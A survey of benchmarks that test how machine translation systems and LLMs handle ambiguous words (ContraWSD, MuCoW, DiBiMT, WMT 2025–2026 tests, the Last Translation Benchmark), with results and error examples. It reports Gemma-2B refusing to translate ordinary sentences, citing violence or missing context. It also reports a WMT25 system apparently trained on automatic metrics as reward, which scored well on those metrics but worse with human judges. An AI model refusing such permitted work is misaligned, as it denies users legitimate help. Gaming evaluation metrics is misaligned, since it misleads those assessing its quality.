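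The network's design also affected scores. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) reports that Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, beat two older designs on ContraWSD by 4 to 8 percentage points.

### Checking what systems write

Forced choice requires access to a system's probabilities, which online translation services usually don't provide. *The Word Sense Disambiguation Test Suite at WMT18* (Rios, Müller and Sennrich, 2018) therefore let systems translate the German sentences freely and checked the English output. This allowed it to test every German–English entry in that year's WMT, the annual machine translation competition.

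This change also led the researchers to drop *Stelle*. In a forced-choice test, they control which English words appear, but a system translating freely may translate it as "position", which has the same ambiguity. The final test suite had 3,249 sentence pairs, covering 20 nouns and 45 senses.

A program searched each translation for words that express the right sense or one of the wrong ones, accepting variants such as "sold" where the reference had "sales". A translation passed if the program found only right words and failed if it found only wrong ones. People judged the remaining 5% or so, in which the program had found both kinds or neither. One of these was a translation of a sentence about hedge funds that uses *Anlagen* twice, both times for investments. The University of Edinburgh's 2017 system translated the first as "assets" and the second as "plants", as in factories.

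Edinburgh's neural systems scored 81% in 2016 and 86% in 2017, and the best entry in 2018 reached 94%. The 2016 neural system chose senses no better than Edinburgh's statistical system from the same year, which also scored 81%. However, the neural system's output was much closer to human translations overall, as measured by BLEU.

Two entries trained without any translated sentence pairs scored 43% and 47%, close to the 20/45, or 44%, that a program with one fixed sense per noun would score if every sense had the same number of sentences. Rios and colleagues observed that both systems mostly repeated one translation whatever the context. One almost always translated *Preis* (price or prize) as "call".

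### MuCoW and automatic construction

In both of these test sets, people had checked the nouns and sorted their translations, which limited the number of words and languages. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2019) automated this work in *The MUCOW test suite at WMT 2019*. Their program first matched words across large collections of translated texts and kept each translation matched to a source word at least ten times. For German *Eingabe*, it found "input" 177 times, "typing" 50 times and "petition" 21 times, among others.

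The program then looked up the source word in BabelNet, kept the translations that BabelNet also listed, and grouped them by sense. BabelNet's senses are often too fine, so the program merged groups that shared a translation. For example, *Eingabe* as data entry and as a factor of production became one sense, because "input" translates both. The program also merged groups whose senses had similar vectors. Finally, it picked sentences for each remaining sense.

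MuCoW has two variants. The scoring variant works like ContraWSD and contains almost 240,000 sentence pairs in 11 language pairs. The translation variant has 15,600 sentences in nine translation directions, and a program checks the output for words listed as correct or incorrect translations.

Automatic construction made this scale possible, but it also introduced errors. The researchers checked the groupings for 50 random German words by hand and found that only 67% of the sense groups were correct. Even a correct group can be too permissive. For "return the pasta to the pot", the accepted translations of "pot" include *Kochtopf* (cooking pot), but also *Blumentopf* (flowerpot) and *Nachttopf* (chamber pot). Martelli and colleagues criticise the assumption behind such lists, that all the synonyms for a sense are interchangeable, and they built DiBiMT by hand instead. A Transformer that passed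 86% of ContraWSD passed only 67% of MuCoW's German–English scoring items. The gap may come partly from harder words and partly from bad items, but the scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

Precision is the most useful figure for the 2019 WMT entries. It is the share of translations with the right word among those that contained any listed word. The researchers counted a translation with both right and wrong words as wrong. They also separated senses whose examples came mostly from film subtitles, because most teams had tuned their systems for news. The strongest English–German entry overall, from Facebook, scored 83% on the other senses and 56% on the subtitle senses. The leading English–Czech entry scored 97% and 80%. The subtitle senses were probably also rarer in the training data, which may explain the drop as much as the unfamiliar style does.

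Precision leaves out many translations. On average, only 69% of the English–German translations contained any listed word, even after the program reduced words to their dictionary forms. The paper defines recall so that the rest count as failures, which would make recall no higher than precision, yet some of the published recall figures are higher. The researchers acknowledge on their code page, Helsinki-NLP's *MuCoW*, that these figures don't follow the paper's definition.

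### Ranking a translation and producing it

A system that gives the right sentence a higher probability than the wrong one may still write something else when it translates. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) used ContraWSD to compare ranking and translation in the same systems in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*. Their Transformer ranked the reference translation first in 90.3% of items. It translated the ambiguous noun correctly in 82.3% of items by the program's count, and in 85.5% after the researchers read the cases the program couldn't classify. An older type of network scored 84.0% on ranking and, after the same manual check, 80.2% on translation.

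Most of the Transformer's gap came from failures other than disambiguation errors. It gave a listed wrong sense to 622 (9.8%) of the 6,330 nouns whose translations Tang and colleagues checked, almost the same as its 9.7% failure rate in forced choice. In most of the other failures, the checking program found neither a right word nor a listed wrong one, for example because the Transformer had left the noun out. Forced choice therefore gave a good estimate of how often this system would choose a wrong sense, though the similar rates don't prove that it failed on the same sentences in both tests.

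The *Schlange* example shows one way a system can rank the correct translation higher but still write the wrong one. At the noun, the invented system gives "snake" a probability of 0.40 and "line" 0.30, so it would write "snake" if it always chose the most probable next word. Beam search would probably keep both versions long enough for the one with "line" to score higher. A bigger difference between ranking and writing is that the forced-choice test supplies a human translator's words up to the noun, while a system that is translating has to produce its own.

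Those supplied words can make a large difference, as Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) found with pronouns in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*. A translator of English "it" into German must choose among *er*, *sie* and *es*, often on the basis of an earlier sentence. Two of their systems had nearly equal forced-choice scores, 76.5% and 77.9%, but when they translated freely, one produced the right pronoun 47.8% of the time and the other 70.5%. When both were given the reference translation up to the pronoun, instead of their own translations, the weaker system rose to 72.2% and the other scored 71.1%.

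Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's systems scored 97% to 98% in forced choice on ContraWSD, about as high as humans, so the test can no longer distinguish good systems. The systems' own translations scored only about 77% to 78%, but that check required the exact word in the reference, so it would reject "queue" where the reference had "line". Tang and colleagues read the unclear cases and found a gap of about five points, which is a better guide to the real difference, at least for their Transformer.

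A system can also fail a forced choice by preferring an error that it would almost never make itself. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, replaced a random noun in German reference translations with *Ding* (thing). Translation systems almost never write *Ding* in this way, yet small systems trained to imitate a larger one gave the nonsensical version the higher score in 5.3% of cases. The rate fell to 1.3% when the original sentences were machine translations instead of human ones. Human translations contain wording that these systems would be unlikely to produce, and the systems rank such wording less reliably. A forced-choice failure rate of a few per cent may therefore be weak evidence of how a system actually translates.

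An altered copy may also score below the reference simply because it is bad English. "Got in the snake for Extranjeros" is odd even to someone who has never seen the German, and Martelli and colleagues warn that systems may reject such sentences for poor fluency. In the Chinese–English items from He and colleagues, too, the English alone was usually enough to identify the answer. A useful check would be to give the references and copies to a language model without the German. If it did nearly as well as the translation system, the score would be weak evidence that the system had worked out the sense from the German.

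A high score on ContraWSD shows that a system doesn't always translate a word the same way, because the test includes many rare senses. But it doesn't show which part of the context the system used. Passports appear much more often in text about queues than in text about snakes, so a system could choose "line" from that association alone, without using the fact that the traveller got into the *Schlange*. None of these test sets changed the irrelevant words in a sentence to see whether the translation stayed the same, as Emelin, Titov and Sennrich did in 2020.

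## DiBiMT: how systems translate words used in rare senses

DiBiMT (Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation) is a set of 667 English sentences, most of which use a word in one of its less common senses. A system translates the sentences, and a program compares the output with hand-checked lists of right and wrong words. Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues (2022) published a first version with about 600 sentences and five target languages: Chinese, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. Martelli and colleagues later added Bulgarian, Dutch and Slovene, rewrote many of the lists and tested 22 systems, up from seven.

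### Sentences and word lists

DiBiMT takes its sentences from WordNet and the English Wiktionary because dictionaries illustrate many senses with a short example, so the sense used in each example is already known. A program kept at most one sentence per sense from each source. It also dropped any sentence in which a correct translation could express another sense of the same English word, the problem that *Stelle* had posed for Rios and colleagues. A translation could still have other meanings if the English word did not share them. For example, the Italian word for an aircraft's bank is *avvitamento*, which can also refer to a screw thread, but "bank" does not have that meaning in English.

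Six annotators then reviewed the 948 remaining sentences and rejected about 30%. They removed idioms, names, incomplete sentences and any sentence whose context did not make the focus word's sense clear. The final set has 350 sentences with nouns and 317 with verbs. The focus words have an average of 10.6 senses, and the average sentence uses roughly the fifth most frequent. The sentences are short, about nine words each in the first version.

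For each target language, every sentence has a list of good translations of the focus word and a list of bad ones. A program drafted the lists from BabelNet, putting words for the intended sense in the good list and words for the other senses in the bad one. Annotators then removed about 60% of BabelNet's suggestions from the good lists and added their own, which make up two thirds of the words in the final good lists. For Bulgarian and Slovene, both figures are above 90%. In the first version of the benchmark, two sentences that used the same sense had identical good lists only 55% of the time, so MuCoW's assumption that synonyms are interchangeable is wrong for a large share of sentences.

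In the first version, any word that the annotators struck from a good list went automatically onto the bad list. Some of these words were BabelNet's mistakes, but others may have expressed the right sense and only sounded wrong in that sentence. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a match with the bad list is usually, but not always, a disambiguation error.

### From a translation to a score

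The checking program first reduces each word of a translation to its dictionary form, so inflected words still match the lists. German needs extra rules because its verbs can split in two. One system translated "The caravan covered almost 100 miles each day" with *legte* near the start of the sentence and *zurück* at the end, and the program has to join them to find *zurücklegen*.

A translation may contain a word from the good list, a word from the bad list, words from both, or no listed word at all. Only about 1% contain both. Far more contain neither. The program leaves both of these groups out of every measure, so

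accuracy = good / (good + bad)

A second measure, Sense Frequency Influence, gives more weight to rarer senses. WordNet ranks the senses of a word by how often they occur in SemCor, a collection of texts that people have labelled with WordNet senses. The commonest sense has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. Each sentence counts in proportion to the rank of its sense:

Sense Frequency Influence = (sum of ranks of the good translations) / (sum of ranks of the good and bad translations)

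Suppose a system translates four sentences whose focus words have senses of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8, and gets only the last one wrong. Its accuracy is 3/4, or 75%, and its Sense Frequency Influence is (1 + 2 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 7/15, or 47%. If it had failed on the most common sense instead, its accuracy would still be 75%, but its Sense Frequency Influence would be 14/15, or 93%. A fifth sentence whose translation contained none of the listed words would not change either figure.

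Martelli and colleagues weight senses by rank rather than raw frequency because few texts have sense labels, which makes the counts for very rare senses unreliable. The weights are still somewhat arbitrary, since there is no reason to treat a word's eighth sense as exactly eight times as important as its first.

Two more measures classify the bad translations by the sense of the English word that each one expresses. The Most Frequent Sense measure is the share of these errors that express the word's most common sense. The More Frequent Sense measure is the share that express any sense more common than the intended one. In the four-sentence example, the only error is on a word whose intended sense has rank 8. If the wrong translation expresses the sense of rank 1, both measures are 100%. If it expresses the sense of rank 3, the first measure is 0% and the second is 100%. When a wrong translation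 fits several senses, the program picks the most common of them, which raises both measures slightly.

### Results for systems up to 2024

The accuracies below are averages over the target languages, for a selection of the 22 systems.

| System | Date | Accuracy | Sense Frequency Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | translations from November 2023 | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 2024 | 69.8% | 60.4% |
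| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 67.3% | 59.7% |
| DeepL | mid-2024 at the latest | 65.7% | 54.7% |
| Tower-7B | 2024 | 60.6% | 49.6% |
| NLLB-200, largest version tested | 2022 | 57.8% | 48.1% |
| Google Translate | mid-2024 at the latest | 56.9% | 48.2% |
| OPUS, multilingual version | 2020 | 20.1% | 14.4% |

All of these systems are old by now, and the article gives no exact date for the DeepL and Google translations.

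A program that always chose WordNet's first sense would pick the intended one in about 13% of the sentences. Most of the systems score far above that, so they must have used the context in some way, though the weakest does not score far above it. In the first version, Campolungo and colleagues also ran ESCHER, a program built solely to choose senses from a list, and it chose correctly in 66% of the English sentences. Of the seven translation systems tested then, only DeepL did better, and only into German and Russian. ESCHER's task was harder in one respect, because it had to separate senses that a target language may translate with the same word.

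The top three systems are LLMs. Martelli and colleagues think they may lead because they were trained on ordinary text, since a rare sense has more chances to appear in the huge amount of untranslated text. The results fit that explanation but don't isolate it, because the systems also differ in size and design. Within the NLLB-200 family, larger size helped, with scores rising from 40.6% at 600 million parameters to 57.8% at 3.3 billion. Training on ordinary text alone was also not enough for the smaller LLMs. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 46.1%, while Tower-7B, the same model with further training on translation and related tasks, scored 60.6%.

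Scores also vary widely by language. DeepL reached 81.9% in German but only 52.4% in Dutch. Dutch had the lowest average of the eight languages, below even Slovene and Bulgarian, which have far less training data. Martelli and colleagues find this counterintuitive and urge developers to investigate. The systems may be worse at translating into Dutch, but each language has its own lists, and stricter lists for Dutch would produce the same pattern.

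### The pull of commoner senses

Accuracy falls steeply as senses get rarer. Martelli and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by how common the word's sense was. On average, the systems were 34.5 percentage points less accurate on senses ranked ninth or lower than on the most common sense.

Accuracy also depends on how many senses a word has, though less strongly. It was 22.6 points lower on average for words with 14 or more senses than for words with fewer than six. The better systems lost 17 points and the weaker ones lost 27. On rare senses, the two groups' losses differed by only about 5 points, so the better systems were nearly as vulnerable to rarity as the weaker ones. The two effects overlap, because only a word with at least nine senses can have a ninth one. Some of the 34.5-point drop for rare senses may therefore come from the number of senses rather than their rarity.

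When the systems mistranslated a word, the translation expressed a more common sense than the intended one 76% of the time, and the word's most common sense 51% of the time. Some of these errors would occur by chance. For a word with ten or eleven senses, used in its fifth or sixth most common sense, a wrong sense picked at random would be more common than the right one a little under half the time, and the most common about a tenth of the time. Both observed figures are well above these rates, even allowing for the fact that the program assigns a doubtful error to the most common sense it fits.

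Strong and weak systems both tend to err toward more common senses. When GPT-4 chose a wrong word, it expressed a more common sense than the intended one 73% of the time, compared with 82% for the weakest system in the table, though GPT-4 made fewer mistakes overall. Mistranslated nouns expressed the word's single most common sense 55% of the time and mistranslated verbs 45%, probably because verbs tend to have a larger number of common senses.

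In the odds calculation for "pen", this behavior means that the prior outweighs the context. Martelli and colleagues suggest that systems rely on the frequencies in their training data whenever they are uncertain. They propose adding more examples of rare senses to the training data, but warn that this could make systems worse at the common ones. They did not test the proposal. Doing so would help to separate two explanations that ContraWSD's scores also left open: too much weight on the common sense of a word, and too few examples of the rare one.

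The ranks are a weak point in this analysis because SemCor consists of texts from the 1960s, so it can't reflect how often people now use newer senses. For example, DiBiMT includes the sentence "You'd better back up these files". The computing sense of "back up" will rank as rare in SemCor, although it probably appears often in the training data of any system trained on web pages. Rios and colleagues avoided this problem in ContraWSD by counting how often each sense occurred in the training data of the systems they tested. That isn't possible for GPT-4 or DeepL, whose training data is not public.

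### What the errors look like

Martelli and colleagues also checked translations by hand and sorted the failures into four kinds. One kind is disambiguation errors, which the test is meant to catch. In "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow", "call" means stop, but many systems used a verb for naming something or contacting someone. Google Translate translated "delivered" in "The pitcher delivered the ball" into Dutch as *afleveren*, which is used for parcels, instead of *gooien* (throw). For a cricket match "washed out" by rain, an OPUS system produced a Bulgarian sentence meaning that the rain had washed the game away.

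Most systems failed in every language on a sentence about a woman "checking out the apples" that a customer has put on a conveyor belt, translating it to mean that she was inspecting them. The sentence doesn't mention a shop, a till or money, but a reader can tell that she is ringing the apples up from knowing what happens to groceries on a belt. Bar-Hillel's toy box example also depends on this kind of everyday knowledge, though here the word "customer" is a useful surface cue as well, and it didn't help these systems either.

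The second kind is omission. M2M100, a 2021 system that covers 100 languages, translated "We drew last time we played" into Italian as *L'ultima volta abbiamo giocato* (the last time we played), which is grammatical but leaves out the result of the match. Some omissions are harmless. DeepL and Google Translate both translated "She needed a fix of chocolate" into Bulgarian as "She needed chocolate", and a human translator might do the same.

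Sometimes a system copies the English word. M2M100 put "backup" at the end of its German sentence about the files instead of the German verb *sichern*.

The last kind, hallucinations, are words that don't correspond to any sense of the English word. M2M100 wrote in Italian that a soldier who "acquitted herself well in battle" had enjoyed herself. GPT-4 translated "The dog's laps were warm and wet" into Italian with "paws" in place of "laps". Other systems made up words. For "The press gang used to impress people into the Navy", one system translated "impress" into Dutch as *beeindruckde*, a made-up word that resembles the German verb for making a good impression. The system had apparently chosen the more common sense of "impress" as well as the wrong language.

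Small LLMs also failed by refusing to translate. Gemma-2B refused to translate "He got life for killing the guard" into German because of the violence, and it rejected a sentence about lines of communication between two firms, citing a lack of context.

Of these failures, only disambiguation errors reliably match a bad list. The Italian sentence without the draw contains no listed word, so it is excluded from the calculation and doesn't lower M2M100's accuracy.

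### The translations that matched no list

Averaged over the systems, 38% of translations contained no listed word. The share was 15% for DeepL and Google Translate, 25% for GPT-4 and 63% for Gemma-2B. Each system's accuracy therefore describes a different selection of sentences. Multiplying out the published rates, language by language, gives a rough picture of what happened to all the translations:

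| System | Good word | Bad word | Left out | Possible range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 21% | 27% | 52% to 79% |
| Gemma2-9B | 44% | 18% | 38% | 44% to 82% |
| DeepL | 55% | 28% | 17% | 55% to 72% |
| Google Translate | 47% | 36% | 17% | 47% to 64% |
| OPUS, multilingual version | 10% | 38% | 53% | 10% to 62% |

The low end of each range assumes that every translation left out was wrong, and the high end assumes that every one was right. The ranges overlap too much to rank the top three systems here. DeepL even produced a listed good word more often than GPT-4 did.

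Some evidence suggests that the higher end is closer to the truth. After a first round of scoring, annotators read the unmatched translations from some of the systems, including DeepL and Google Translate, and added words to the lists. They didn't read GPT-4's translations. Even so, the longer lists raised the share of GPT-4's translations with a good word from about 24% to 52%, while the share with a bad word stayed at about 21%. Almost all of the newly matched translations were therefore correct, and many of the remaining ones probably are too. If so, GPT-4's real accuracy in November 2023 was higher than 71%. DeepL's lead in good words also looks less impressive, because the annotators had extended the lists after reading its translations.

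Unmatched translations from weaker systems are mostly wrong. Campolungo and colleagues had annotators examine 70 unmatched translations per language from the seven systems in the first version of the benchmark. About 23% were unrelated to the source, 19% omitted the focus word, 5% left it in English and 18% contained a wrong word that was missing from the bad list. Only 11% contained a right word that was missing from the good list. Most of the rest went unmatched because of errors by the software that splits sentences into words and finds their dictionary forms. Leaving out unmatched translations therefore probably raises the scores of weak systems and lowers those of strong ones, so the real gap between them may be wider than the gap in reported accuracy.

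The absolute scores depend heavily on the lists. The same DeepL translations scored 40% before the annotators extended the lists and 66% afterwards, and Google Translate's rose from 34% to 57%. The order of the systems barely changed, and GPT-4, Gemma2-9B and GPT-3.5 were the top three both times, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Whether the sentences are fair

Martelli and colleagues did not test human translators, so nobody knows whether 71% is far below a professional's score or fairly close to it. On ContraWSD, one person for each language pair got well over 90% of a sample right.

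The annotators judged that each sentence settles the sense of its focus word, but they worked from a spreadsheet that showed the definition next to the sentence, and a sentence seems clearer when one already knows what it means. A reader who hasn't just been told that a lap can be a lick might have to read "The dog's laps were warm and wet" twice. If several readers had chosen the sense without seeing the definition, their agreement would have shown how many sentences are as clear as the annotators believed.

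Some of the English is also old-fashioned. The program left out Wiktionary examples marked as archaic or slang but did not filter WordNet examples in this way. One sentence reads "An example is the best agency of instruction", where "agency" means a way of achieving something. In February 2023 DeepL translated it into Italian as *agenzia*, which means an organisation such as a travel agency. Few people write "agency" this way now, but the sentence still rules out an organisation, since an example can't be one. A system that tracked meaning closely could have avoided the mistake. "Beg the point in the discussion" is a worse test. Here "beg" means something like "evade", and a reader who has never come across that use gets almost no help from the other words. Several systems left the verb out of their translations. An error on a sentence like this shows a gap in vocabulary and gives little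 evidence of how a system uses context.

It is unclear how many of the 667 sentences have such problems. These problems can't explain all the failures, because systems also failed on everyday uses such as a ship calling at a port or a pitcher delivering a ball.

### Sentences that models may have seen before

All the source sentences were public before DiBiMT existed. WordNet lists "he poured a shot of whiskey" with the definition "a small drink of liquor", and anyone can download WordNet and Wiktionary. If an LLM was trained on a large part of the web, its training data probably includes many of the sentences next to an explanation of the focus word. Campolungo and colleagues released the first version as a closed benchmark with a public leaderboard, which makes it harder to train a system on the answers but doesn't hide the English sentences.

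Seeing a test sentence with its definition in training could help an LLM a great deal, even without the translation, because the hard part of the task is working out the sense. It would help a system trained only on translated sentence pairs much less, unless the pairs happened to include dictionary examples. Some of the lead that LLMs have over DeepL and NLLB-200 could therefore come from familiarity with the sentences. No one has reported how large this effect is. Researchers could test for it by writing new sentences for the same 525 senses and checking whether accuracy falls.

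However, familiarity can't explain GPT-4's errors. About a fifth of its translations contained a word from the bad list, even though its training data may well have included the meanings of the sentences.

### Models since 2024

None of these results covers a model released after 2024. Iyer, Chen and Birch had already run LLMs on the first version of DiBiMT in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions DiBiMT as one of the tests for LLM translation, but evaluates its own models on a different benchmark. In 2026 Navigli, one of DiBiMT's creators, cited the benchmark to support the claim that "disambiguation biases in MT persist". That was true of the systems in the table, but we can't tell from the table whether it is still true of the models people use now.

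There appears to be no published DiBiMT result for any model from 2025 or 2026, so the accuracy of current models on this test is unknown. Better scores on general translation aren't good evidence of better disambiguation, because Martelli and colleagues found that the usual quality measures barely reflect even large differences in it.

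## How current systems do in wider translation tests

Other tests of systems from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure the quality of whole passages. Two deal with ambiguous words more directly. An English–Russian test from 2025 has a separate category for ambiguity, and a 2026 benchmark collects sentences that leading models get wrong.

### Translation quality as a whole

For most language pairs at WMT's 2025 competition, professional translators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and did at least as well as the human translation in 10 of those. From English into Russian it averaged 83.4, against 70.5 for the human translation. To make the news, speech and social media texts difficult, the organisers used a program that predicts from the source text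 alone how well systems will translate it, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted scores.

For the next competition, in October 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate nearly every system instead of using automatic scores to drop the weakest. The texts were probably also harder. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere calls an extended version of the 2024 test set significantly easier than the 2026 set and mostly "solved" by the best systems.

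*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator and its ranking of the 2026 translations. Human post-edited translations, which are normally corrected machine drafts, had the best average rank, 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. The ranking includes no human judgements, so it may partly reflect which styles the evaluator scores highly.

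### How an overall score can miss a wrong sense

The English passages at WMT25 averaged between 95 and 179 words, depending on the kind of text. One mistranslated word is easy to overlook at that length. A researcher who rechecked some of the English–Serbian translations found that the annotators had left some obviously wrong words unmarked, including words that don't exist in Serbian, and had marked some correct passages as errors.

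Automatic scores can be less accurate than human ratings. In one WMT26 passage, apparently about a racehorse, "travelling beautifully" means running well. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) print four Czech translations of the passage. Google Translate used *cestoval* (went on a journey), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol used *běžel* (ran), and the human translator used *cválal* (galloped). Human raters gave Google's version 70%, the lowest of the four, but it scored 86% on an automatic measure, the highest. Zouhar and colleagues describe the errors in this passage as mostly matters of preference, but *cestoval* looks like a plain disambiguation error.

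Martelli and colleagues studied the problem more systematically by comparing DiBiMT accuracy with four common automatic measures. They had systems translate two standard test sets, Flores-200 (sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage) and Medline-2022 (mostly abstracts of biomedical papers). Two of the measures, BLEU and chrF++, count the strings of words or characters that a translation shares with a human one. BERTScore compares a language model's vectors for the words in the two texts. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings.

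To see whether a measure puts systems in the same order as DiBiMT, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.82 means 91% of the pairs are in the same order.

On Flores-200, tau was 0.71 to 1.00 for six of the eight target languages, 0.56 to 0.67 for Slovene, and 0.11 to 0.24 for Chinese. On Medline-2022, which covers only five of the languages, tau was 0.60 to 0.82 for four of them and about 0.5 for Chinese. Systems that do well on DiBiMT therefore usually get good general scores as well. This doesn't show that the measures detect wrong senses, because a system that is good at ambiguous words is probably good at most other things too.

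DiBiMT accuracy rises by more than 15 points from the smallest to the largest version of NLLB-200, but all four general measures rise only modestly. Most of the general measures also rank M2M100 differently than DiBiMT does, which suggests that the model translates fairly well overall but has particular trouble with ambiguous words.

A large improvement on rare word senses can almost disappear in an average score. Suppose that one sentence in 50 contains a word in a rare sense, and that mistranslating the word lowers the sentence's score by 20 points out of 100. (Both figures are invented.) If a system's accuracy on such words rises from 41% to 58%, it corrects 17% of those sentences, or about one sentence in 300 overall, and its average score rises by about 0.07 points. BLEU also treats all mismatches alike. If the human translation of *Schlange* is "line", BLEU penalizes "queue" as much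 as "snake". Martelli and colleagues leave open whether the main fault lies with the measures or with test sets that contain too few ambiguous words.

Developers can also train a system to do well on automatic measures. At WMT25, automatic scores put the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human judges usually placed it lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this is because its developers used two automatic measures as the reward during training.

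Many evaluators now use LLMs to grade translations. *Hy-MT3* reports that at WMT26, LLM graders matched human scores clearly better than older measures such as chrF and COMET. However, an LLM that misreads a word when translating may misread it the same way when grading.

### The ambiguity category in an English–Russian test

WMT also lets researchers add their own sentences to the competition to test particular difficulties. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses 465 English items covering 55 linguistic phenomena in 13 categories, and reports results for ten leading systems.

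Each translation either passes or fails. Handwritten search patterns and a store of right and wrong translations from earlier years settle a little over half the cases, and linguists read the rest. The standard is what a university would expect from students training to be professional translators, so a clumsy but understandable translation can fail. These are the results for the categories closest to word sense:

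| Category | Items | Average of ten systems | Lowest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | 10 | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| False friends (words that resemble a foreign word with a different meaning) | 8 | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Verb semantics | 7 | 81.4% | 42.9% |
| Multiword expressions, such as idioms | 55 | 80.4% | 67.3% |
| All 13 categories | 465 | 89.9% | 83.7% |

Lexical ambiguity was the easiest category. Eight systems passed every item, Yandex's system failed one, and UvA-MT failed two, for a total of three failures in 100 judgements.

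Ten items are very few, though. A system that gets about 85% of items right in the long run would pass all ten in one test out of five. The paper also doesn't print any of the items, so a reader can't judge how rare the senses are or how much the sentences help.

Systems also chose wrong senses elsewhere in the test. In an item about two senators who are persuaded to "jointly sponsor the legislation", they typically used the Russian word *sponsor*, which suggests a financial backer and rarely refers to a politician who introduces a bill. Many systems also translated "expertise" as *ekspertiza*, which normally means an examination by an expert. Literal translations of idioms often involve wrong senses too, because the system has given the words their ordinary meanings. The 97.0% therefore covers only the items in the test's ambiguity category, not every choice of sense that the systems made.

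SportsEval, another test at the same competition, gave a less favourable result. It has 300 English passages about football, basketball, chess, gymnastics and golf for translation into Icelandic. The passages contain 971 uses of specialist terms, and many words in sport have several meanings. Kocmi and colleagues summarise the finding as "considerable challenges" for current systems, so near-perfect results in Russian may not carry over to a language with much less training data.

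### Why the DiBiMT scores are so much lower

GPT-4 had the highest accuracy on DiBiMT, 71%. A system with that accuracy would pass ten items in a row only about 3% of the time, so there are better explanations than luck for eight perfect scores.

The English–Russian test used newer systems, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, while DiBiMT's GPT-4 translations date from November 2023. The newer systems may be better at choosing senses.

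DiBiMT selects sentences for rare senses, but Manakhimova and colleagues did not. If an item allowed several readings, they favoured the most expected one and disregarded unusual contexts. A tendency to choose common senses lowers a system's score on DiBiMT but may raise it under this rule.

Finally, people read every English–Russian translation that the search patterns couldn't classify. DiBiMT leaves out unmatched translations, which probably makes GPT-4's score too low. No system appears in both sets of results, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

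### The Last Translation Benchmark

Ordinary test sets have become too easy to tell strong systems apart. Zouhar and colleagues therefore built the Last Translation Benchmark from inputs that leading models fail to translate. Between May and September 2026, 307 people contributed 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. About 95% are texts, with an average of 20 words, and the rest include images, audio or video. An input enters the benchmark in five steps:

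1. A contributor writes an input and a correct translation of it.
2. A website shows the contributor translations by up to ten models.
3. The contributor writes one or more rules that any correct translation must satisfy.
4. An LLM checks every translation against the rules. The contributor's own translation must pass, and no more than two of the machine translations may.
5. Another contributor who knows both languages checks that the input is fair, meaning that an expert could translate it correctly.

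The instructions use the ambiguous word "match" to explain fairness. "We wanted to start a fire so we looked for a match" is acceptable, but "We looked for a match" is not, because nothing indicates which kind of match it is.

### Two nurses and a men's record

One English–Czech input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The English word "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but the usual Czech words, *sestra* and *zdravotní sestra*, refer to a woman. *Sestra* alone can also mean "sister". Only men can hold a men's record, so both nurses are men.

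Czech numbers and adjectives agree with the noun, so the choice of noun affects them too. The human translator wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, which is masculine throughout and uses a slightly broader noun meaning "health workers". Google Translate wrote *dvě nové sestry*, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote *dvě nové zdravotní sestry*. Both phrases are feminine. All three systems also translated "men's" correctly, so in each of their translations two women hold a men's record.

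The prior odds favour women. If one nurse in ten were a man (again an invented figure), two nurses chosen at random would both be men only one time in a hundred. But women can't hold the record, so the end of the sentence should override these odds completely.

This is not strictly a disambiguation error, because "nurse" has a single sense here that Czech divides by sex, much as German divides "wall" into *Wand* and *Mauer*. But the systems still made the kind of mistake that DiBiMT measures, since they kept the usual word when the sentence ruled it out. If the sentence said "women's" instead of "men's", the feminine words would be correct, so a system that always wrote *sestry* would get it right without using the evidence.

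### Pass rates and general scores

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 text inputs, chosen partly for their difficulty. A model passes an input only if its translation satisfies all the rules. In the results selected here, Gemma 4, an LLM from Google, checked whether each translation satisfied them. It also gave each translation a general quality score without seeing the rules.

| Translator | Inputs passed | General score out of 100 |
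|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0% | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 77.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 |
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 2.1% | 47.1 |

Later models such as GPT-6.1-Sol are not among the 29.

Four of these models had better general scores than the human contributors, although the models broke at least one rule on more than half of the inputs. The same LLM could detect the errors when it was given a rule specifying what to check. The human pass rate is less impressive than it seems because the people who wrote the translations also wrote the rules.

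To check the rules, the researchers asked 22 other people to rate translations of 317 inputs. Without the rules, these raters gave the human translations 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. With the rules, they gave the human translations 90.8 and Gemini's 68.1. They may have overlooked some errors at first, or reading the rules may have led them to care about points they would otherwise have thought minor. Either way, people who know both languages can also miss or forgive the error that a test sentence is meant to expose.

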